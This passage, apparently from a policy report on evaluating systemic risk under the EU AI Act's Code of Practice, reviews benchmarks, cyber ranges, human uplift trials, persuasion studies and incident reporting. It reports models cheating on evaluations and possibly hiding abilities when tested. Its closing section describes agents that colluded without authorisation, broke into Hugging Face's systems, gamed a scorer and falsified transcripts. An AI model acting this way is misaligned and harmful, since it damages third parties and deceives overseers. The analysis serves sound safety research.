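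Tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage, and some of his examples measure something else. He lists TruthfulQA under manipulation, but it checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. His only example for loss of control is the "time horizon" developed by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures autonomy, and a very autonomous model could still stop whenever it is told to.

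Vanschoren proposes testing in two tiers to save money. Every model would undergo cheap tests of general capability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, raised a red flag or were meant for sensitive uses would undergo the expensive safety tests. The plan's weakness is that the cheap tier has to detect manipulation and loss of control, the two risks with the least developed benchmarks.

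He also suggests a "dual trigger" for the Act's top tier that would combine general capability with harmful tendencies found in testing. He reasons that a model below the frontier may still be easy to misuse, though harmful tendencies alone would probably not satisfy the Act's definition of systemic risk.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured gaps in benchmark coverage by counting questions. They took 22 capabilities and tendencies from the Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk. They identified commonly used benchmarks from the public reports of five large developers and chose six benchmarks to analyse, including a newer one that the reports did not mention. Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand. An AI model that agreed well with the experts then labelled all 194,955 questions, sometimes giving a question several labels.

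| Capability or tendency | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods ("hallucination") | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.3% |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability | 17 | 0.01% |
| Power-seeking or resisting changes to its goals | 15 | 0.01% |
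| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% |
| Evading oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI models | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict with other AI models | 0 | 0% |

Some of the large numbers overstate how well a risk is covered. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues grouped the labels by systemic risk and found harmful manipulation to be 88% covered. Nearly all of that coverage comes from questions about falsehoods and bias, and only the 642 questions in the fourth row test manipulation itself.

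The zeros also need careful interpretation because the six benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning. Prandi and colleagues left out specialist tests such as SecureBio's biosecurity questions, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use. They conclude that no established methods exist for detecting self-replication, but the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its publications, shows that the institute had released RepliBench, a benchmark for that ability, a few months earlier. The check against human experts also provides little evidence about the rarest categories. If 17 questions in 194,955 concern weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the check could not show whether the AI model was missing such questions.

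The count shows that a provider cannot meet its duties by citing the benchmarks that usually appear in release announcements. The provider has to use specialist tests for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and build them where none exist.

### A letter grade for systemic risk

EuroSafeAI, a research organisation, has tried to get more out of existing benchmarks. Its Systemic Risk Index, published in September 2026, is a public website that grades models and their developers on the four specified risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, explain the method. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, linked each benchmark to a type of harm and each harm to one of the four risks, and tested 18 models on three versions of the items:

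- **Baseline:** the item as published. It does not count towards the grade, because a model may have seen it in training.
- **Perturbed:** the same request in different words, in a more formal or casual tone, in a different framing, or followed by a request to reconsider the answer.
- **Agentic:** the request set in an invented job, with instructions, background documents and pressure to get the work done.

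A fixed rule or a pair of AI judges scores each answer, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. The average score gives equal weight to the perturbed and agentic versions. The worst-case score takes each item's lowest result and averages those. Five of the 18 models show how much the versions can differ:

| Model | Baseline | Perturbed | Agentic | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
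| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |

The perturbations changed no model's average result by more than 3.5 points. The invented jobs changed results much more, from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 8. Qwen 3.7 Flash looked slightly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on the published items but scored 24 points lower in the job scenarios, so a ranking of the two models based only on the published items would have been wrong for that kind of work.

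Worst-case scores were about 15 to 37 points below the averages, but part of that gap comes from how worst-case scores are calculated. If a model answers safely 90% of the time on each of five versions of an item, independently, its average score is 90. It answers all five safely only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score is 59. A large gap therefore doesn't show that any particular wording is dangerous. The gap still matters for misuse, because an attacker needs only one version that works.

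The new versions also have to test the same harm as the original. A human rater compared 96 pairs and judged that both versions tested the same harm in 83% of them. For manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and half of the changes of tone passed, though the rater saw only eight of each. Some of the manipulation score therefore probably measures something other than what the original benchmarks tested.

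The website converts scores into 15 grades from F- to A+. The published grades fit equal bands of about 6.7 points, so switching from the average to the worst case lowers every model by at least two grades. A company's overall grade matches a simple average of its four risk scores. For example, Anthropic's B+ includes an A- for weapons and a C+ for manipulation. Under the Code, however, a good result on one risk can't make up for a bad one on another, because each risk has to be acceptable.

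Users can also choose how much a model's general capability counts against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* a capability score from a separate index and *w* a weight between 0 and 1, then:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

At *w* = 0, a capable model with *s* = 90 and *c* = 60 leads a weak one with *s* = 60 and *c* = 20 by 90 to 60. At *w* = 0.5, the weak model leads by 69 to 60. The data cannot determine the right weight, so the order of the two models depends on how dangerous the user thinks capability is.

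A letter grade can support a modest claim, for example that one model responded unsafely to this set of requests much more often than another. The gap between Anthropic's B+ and Mistral's F+ is probably too large to be due to how the requests happened to be worded. A poor grade could give a provider reason to investigate.

A good grade could not show that a risk is acceptable, because the Code's systemic risk tiers are mainly levels of capability, whereas the index, with the weight at zero, measures behaviour. A model that is able to explain how to make a weapon but refuses to can get an A, and the grade provides little information about what happens when someone gets past the refusal. Emmerson and colleagues do not present the index as a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. But of 21 people who tried the website, 20 said they understood what the score represents and only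 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

### The Zero Energy cyber range

Simulated environments give more direct evidence of capability. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range without human help. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had left a way in for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one and gave it stronger security controls. The results come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

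| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

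Twelve runs are enough for a fairly strong conclusion. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this range is at least about 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05, the calculation used earlier for clean trials). Cost would not deter many attackers. The Code assumes that the criminal groups providers must protect their own models against have budgets of up to €1 million per operation, which would pay for thousands of runs like these.

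Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits, each of which affects a different part of the inference.

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure capability, but the public uses the models with safeguards on. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want broader access. The result shows what the model could do for someone who stole it, got past the safeguards or abused approved access, but not how likely any of those is. The Code requires the provider to test its safeguards separately.

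Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network. The test provides no evidence that the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. A 15-hour run might give an attentive security team time to respond.

A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login details. In effect, they started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is strong evidence that they can take over a hardened network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

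Other features of the test may have made it harder or easier than a real attack. The models had no internet access, which probably held them back. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

Despite all these limits, the evidence still shows that the models can plan and carry out a long attack on a hardened network by themselves. That alone would be enough reason for a provider to include such an attack in its risk scenarios. It also supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety framework. But it doesn't establish the probability that a particular hospital or company would fall to such an attack.

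Models are improving quickly, which limits how long any such finding holds. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small and weakly defended network. About seven months later, in mid-November, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a new range that it had spent five months building and expected to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used. A provider that had concluded in April that models could defeat only weak networks would have needed to revise its assessment within the year. Evaluators also can't use the success rate on Zero Energy to tell whether the next model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can still compare time and cost.

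### Elicitation and the meaning of a low score

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret than the Astra models' success because, as Thesis9 notes, the model might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do, to be at least state of the art. The European Commission's text mentions giving the model more computing power or better tools, improving the prompts, and training the model further for the task. The provider must at least match the skill of the attackers in its scenarios and the tools that ordinary customers are likely to connect to the model.

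Limits on computation can greatly change a result. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but half of them cost about $168 or more. If the institute had stopped every run at $100, at most 6 would have finished, and the model would have looked unreliable. The AI Security Institute has found that raising such limits changes the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

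Some invented figures illustrate why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 50% chance that its model can carry out a certain attack. A capable model passes the test 90% of the time with good elicitation, but only 50% of the time with poor elicitation. A model that lacks the ability passes by accident 1% of the time.

| Elicitation | Chance that the model is capable if it passes | Chance that it is capable if it fails |
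|---|---|---|
| Good | 99% | 9% |
| Poor | 98% | 34% |

A pass is nearly conclusive either way, but a failure reassures the provider only if the elicitation was good.

High scores can also mislead, because a model may pass a test by cheating. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model without the ability being tested could pass 20% of the time by cheating, a pass under poor elicitation would leave only a 71% chance that the model has the ability. Testers can largely avoid this error by reading the record of what the model did.

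Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that does so might hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make it look safer than it is. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires providers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, but more computation or better prompts may not solve this problem.

### The shortcut for similar models

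Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a model can qualify as "similarly safe or safer" partly through reassuring results on light-weight benchmarks. The provider of such a model does not have to get it independently evaluated before release, give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. These exemptions remove several of the checks that might reveal a mistake in the benchmarks.

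To take this shortcut, the provider must use state-of-the-art benchmarks that cover both general ability and the specific risk, and must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

Irregular's tests would probably have stopped OpenAI from treating GPT-6 Astra as no more dangerous in cyber offence than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did better in all three test suites, and it averaged 59% on one set of multi-step attacks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests were much smaller than Zero Energy but still showed that the new model was more capable.

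Small differences between models are harder to detect with a short benchmark. On a benchmark of 200 questions, two models that both score 90% could differ in true ability by about six percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.06). If the newer model completes each step of an attack 95% of the time instead of 90%, it would finish a 32-step attack in 19% of its runs instead of 3%. The Code allows providers to disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but a short benchmark cannot rule out a six-fold increase like this one.

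Comparing two models cancels some errors, because a poor prompt may lower both scores equally. The comparison is unreliable when the newer model needs to be tested differently. DeepSeek-R1, which ran out of tokens in the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, scored below the older model it was built on. A provider relying on those scores alone might have judged it the less capable model. A provider could make the same mistake with a newer model that is better at recognising tests, and raising the token limit would not fix it.

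The strength of the benchmark evidence therefore depends on the risk and on how the two models are related. Benchmarks are probably good enough for cyber offence when a provider has already assessed a model and releases a smaller version made in the same way. They are much weaker for a new generation of model, or one trained to reason differently. Vanschoren found that benchmarks for loss of control and harmful manipulation are at an early stage, so for these risks a provider will often have no light-weight test good enough to justify the shortcut. It should then do the full assessment, even if the new model looks very much like the old one.

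## Experiments with human participants

Benchmarks and cyber ranges test a model by itself, but in many misuse scenarios a person does the work with the model's help. That person may ask the wrong questions, misread the answers, or find the same information with a search engine. To measure uplift, researchers need to know how well similar people would do without the model.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, show how much a control group matters. In this study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level, depending on the field. But the radiological field was the only one in which people who used the model wrote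 materially better plans than the control group, who had only the internet. Without that group, the study would have raised the same concern about all four fields.

A control group is only useful if it resembles the group with the model. If participants could choose their group, the more able or more curious might pick the model, and researchers could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of ability. In a randomised controlled trial, participants are assigned at random, so the groups (or "arms") are alike on average in everything except access to the model. The trial can then measure how much more often people like the participants succeed because they have the model, which no benchmark can do.

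### What the control group should have

In most uplift trials, the control group can use the internet but not AI. These trials measure what AI adds to existing tools, which is the comparison Bommasani and his co-authors want. The AI Act compares the most advanced models with weaker ones, so a trial meant to inform that comparison should give the control group an older model.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was harmless, but the same design would suit a misuse scenario.

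It may soon be the only practical design. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that people in the control group may use a chatbot at home. Either would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. One arm of 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

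The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone and used harmless materials to complete five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find the methods themselves. The staff who assessed the results did not know which arm a sample came from.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates (the risk ratio) is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about as compatible with model access cutting the success rate by three quarters as with it multiplying the rate by 2.6. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*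 (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies a positive effect.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without completed the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (This interval and the earlier one have the same upper end by coincidence.) The pooled estimate uses far more data than the nine successes, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis, because researchers who choose a method after seeing the results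 have more chances to find a pattern.

### Tasks at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect. Its 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models outscored those with only the internet on seven of the eight benchmarks, and beat experts without AI on three of the four that had expert scores.

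The paper describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure and rise faster than the chance of success. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so novices with models were right about three and a half times as often.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
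|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Assignment | Random | Random for some tasks, fixed alternation for others |
| Success with the internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with models | 5.2% | Just over 17% |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.79 | About 3.5 |

The computer-based study has a weaker design. Ten people answered all the questions in six of the benchmarks, alternating between working with the models and without them. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't rule out that participants used other chatbots when they weren't supposed to. But cheating in the control condition would have made the measured effect smaller, and an effect this large is unlikely to come from the alternation alone.

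### How both results can be right

The effect in the laboratory was very probably smaller, since chance does not explain the gap well. If the odds ratio of 4.16 had applied there, about 23% of the people with models would have completed the core tasks. That would be 3.4 times the control group's rate, well above the upper end of the interval.

The usual explanation is that models provide knowledge, but laboratory work also requires skills that people learn only through practice. Other evidence supports this. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan as those with only the internet. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos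 show physical technique.

But lack of practical skill was only part of the problem. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues published a new analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 of the 77 participants with access to models had chosen the right materials, because the items they requested included them. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination in their last attempt.

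Twelve of these 29 people (41%) then succeeded, or 21% of all 56, so the practical part may have stopped fewer people than it first seemed. The 29 were probably more able than the rest, so 41% may overstate how often novices in general would succeed. But the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift.

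Participants also did not use the models as well as they could have. In the laboratory study, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. In the computer-based study, models alone often did better than novices who used them. On one benchmark, the best model alone scored 61%, compared with 42% for novices with models.

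In a risk-assessment scenario, the results of Zhang and colleagues apply to the steps of learning, design and planning, and those of Hong and colleagues apply to doing the work. Neither study covers obtaining the materials, avoiding the police or using a weapon.

Uplift at one step raises the overall chance of success even if an experiment finds no uplift at another, because the chances multiply. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of producing a correct plan from 5% to 17%, while the chance of then completing the laboratory work stays at 6%. The chance of doing both more than triples, from 0.3% to about 1%. That is still low, and whether the increase matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do.

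### How many people a trial needs

The laboratory trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. If *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, and 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the effect (the test's power). For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

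*n* = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.0044 ≈ 320

| Success with the model (6.6% without) | Ratio | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 | About 1,640 |
| 13.2% | 2 | About 320 |
| 19.8% | 3 | About 100 |
| 26.4% | 4 | About 50 |

With 76 and 77 people in its two groups, the trial had only about a 28% chance of detecting a true doubling by this calculation. Hong and colleagues put their chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at 36%, using a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and so has more power. Detecting an effect as small as their pooled estimate would have required more than twenty times as many people.

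From pilot simulations, the researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with access to models to complete the core tasks. About 75 people in each arm would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and a trial yields little information when hardly anyone succeeds, however many hours people work.

Tasks can also be too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol, which left little room for a model to help. A task that about 30% of people complete unaided is much more informative, because a trial could detect a doubling of that rate with only about 40 people in each arm. If a task is too hard, researchers can get closer to that rate by simplifying it or counting partial progress, but the trial then measures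 something further from the actual harm.

### What "no significant difference" allows a regulator to say

The phrase means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may be equally compatible with a large one. From the laboratory trial, a regulator could fairly say that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks, because the 95% interval for the completion rate among those with models reaches only about 13%. The regulator could also say that the models probably did not triple the success rate.

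The trial could not rule out that the models helped, because the interval includes a doubling. It provides even less assurance about later models.

A provider that wants to show that a model falls below one of its systemic risk tiers needs a different test. It should state in advance the smallest uplift that would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies below that value. The laboratory result's interval ends at 2.62, so it would fall below a tier set at a tripling of novices' success, but with little room for a safety margin. The same result would not show that the model falls below a tier set at a doubling.

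Gupta and colleagues set their thresholds before collecting data, which stops a provider from changing them once it knows the result. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. By this rule, the model gave no material uplift in biology.

The rule has a serious flaw, however, because a small study is less likely to find a significant difference, which makes it easier for a model to pass. Each group in each field had only 35 to 49 people, and correcting for multiple measures reduced the statistical power further. The reassuring result in biology may partly reflect the size of the study. The same applies to the repeat of the radiological test, which found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold after Amazon had retrained it and updated its filters.

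*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports state which effects an experiment had enough power to detect. The AI Office could ask for this in every Model Report that relies on a null result. A wide interval around the estimated effect should count against release, like any other gap in the evidence.

### Experiments on persuasion

Studies of manipulation seldom lack statistical power, because researchers can recruit thousands of people online. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, then rated the statement again. The models argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

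The conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of their factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also took a small open model with 8 billion parameters and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching the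 older GPT-4o version, even though the small model would fall below a threshold based on training compute.

A campaign without AI would still use leaflets, volunteers or professional canvassers, so comparing AI with no persuasion overstates what AI adds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions.

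| AI conversation compared with | Extra change of opinion (points) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 9.4 | 2025 |
| A 200-word message written by AI | 2.9 to 3.6 | 2025 |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 | 2026 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 2026 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 2026 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how fast and how much they write. When the researchers made a model write messages as short as a debater's, and at the same pace, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

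### From a changed opinion to harm in society

None of these figures measures harmful manipulation as the Code defines it. A model can change someone's mind with accurate facts, without distorting anything, and 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were rated accurate in fact-checks. To measure harmful manipulation, a provider would have to separate the effect of false or deceptive arguments from that of other arguments.

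Opinions are also a poor guide to behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after talking to a model. In the second of their two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the model versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other). The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A provider that tests only opinions could therefore misjudge which model is more dangerous, and overlook the risk that a model mobilises people who already support a cause.

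Most of the effect on opinions also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the comparison with human persuaders, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The remaining 1.9 points are notable for a single conversation, but a provider that used the 12.9-point figure in its risk model would overstate the lasting change almost sevenfold.

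The largest unknown is how many people would have such a conversation if nobody paid them. If a campaign got 1% of a country's adults to talk to its chatbot, and the effects were the same as in that experiment, average opinion in the country would move by 0.13 points at first and by 0.02 points after some months. If a popular assistant used by half the population argued for the same side, the figures would be about 6.5 points and 1 point, which could matter in a close referendum. The two scenarios differ only in reach, which the experiments did not measure, and both calculations leave out rival campaigns with their own chatbots.

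Smaller audiences can matter too, because the Code's definition of harmful manipulation includes attempts to influence powerful decision-makers. Experiments with paid members of the public provide little evidence about how a minister or a judge would respond.

### Cost, participants and timing

A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), said that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A trial able to detect a doubling would cost about $8 million at the same cost per participant, though the true figure would be lower because many of the costs are fixed. Whether the AI Office could require a provider to run such a trial depends on proportionality. Testing several models in one trial would spread the cost.

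The most realistic experiments would be unethical. Researchers can't let novices work with a dangerous pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes or ask experts to rate written plans. In persuasion experiments, participants agree to take part, whereas the targets of a real campaign may not know that anyone is trying to influence them.

The people who volunteer also differ from those in the risk scenarios. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, and participants received an hourly wage whether or not they succeeded. A determined attacker might persist longer and learn to use the models better. Teams of trained scientists may pose a greater danger than novices, but they are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when they are trying to design something new.

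Timing is probably the most serious limitation. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. In cyber offence, the research question itself can go out of date. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. By April, Claude Mythos Preview could take over the institute's small simulated network by itself, and a trial of novices cannot measure the risk from a model that can act without them.

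The METR article proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from any model's release, and using the results to check whether cheaper benchmarks predict uplift. Providers could then rely on those benchmarks between trials. The article acknowledges that this works only if a provider can tighten its safeguards after a bad result and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A provider that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it would need the evidence before release.

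## Evidence from released models, incidents and outside inspection

Benchmarks and trials imitate use, but after release a provider can observe how people use the model on real targets. It may find a kind of misuse that nobody had written a scenario for, or learn whether real security teams stop an attack that worked on a simulated network. With good records, it can also estimate how often such events happen.

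The Code requires a full assessment before release, when the new model has no record of public use. If a provider included a risk in its assessment only after an incident, people would already have been harmed. Incidents with older models can supply some of the missing evidence, but a new capability may have no precedent.

### What providers must watch and report

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires monitoring from a model's release until its retirement. Suggested methods in the European Commission's text include collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as a hidden chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers).

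The provider must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need that last version because a model's refusals can hide what it can do. The provider may not train on the evaluators' test runs without permission. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, but it writes those criteria itself, and the Code does not define "an adequate number".

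Commitment 9 covers serious incidents and sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

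The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a provider that monitors poorly has longer to report after an incident. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the response. A root cause analysis can follow, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

Providers do not have to report near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, separately. They include near misses in a report on a serious incident only if these form a pattern connected to it, although a near miss can also require them to update their Model Report. This limited reporting is a weakness, because near misses are probably more common than serious incidents and would give the AI Office more data.

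### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face has published an account, as have the company that ran the models and a team of outside investigators.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's production infrastructure over a weekend, took credentials and accessed a limited set of internal datasets. The company reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell from it which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download, both of which implied that a person had misused a model.

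According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own models attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability run with reduced safeguards. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

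OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, so early reports of a single rogue agent were misleading.

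The three accounts establish what happened much better than why:

| Question | What the records show | What investigators inferred |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents want? | Their chains of thought discuss how the test's automated scorer works | METR: mainly to understand the scorer. OpenAI: looking up solutions was a primary driver |
| Why did they persist? | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Tasks that seemed impossible pushed them towards cheating |
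| Where did the behaviour come from? | Unauthorised communication became more frequent during an earlier training run | It spread from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate |

The inference about persistence is fairly strong, because the unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test but were heavily over-represented on the board. The claim that training explains the behaviour is weaker, because OpenAI has not reported training a comparable model without the cooperative tasks to see whether the behaviour disappears.

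The conclusions about motive depend on transcripts that the agents had reasons to falsify. Many believed the scorer would read their transcripts and looked for ways to alter them. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It also delegated much of the reading to AI agents it describes as "often-unreliable".

The attack provides evidence about cyber offence that the Zero Energy range did not, because the range had no security team. Models got into the production systems of a real technology company, though the company detected the intrusion. But this took hundreds of agents with reduced safeguards and a very large amount of computation, so it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with a released model.

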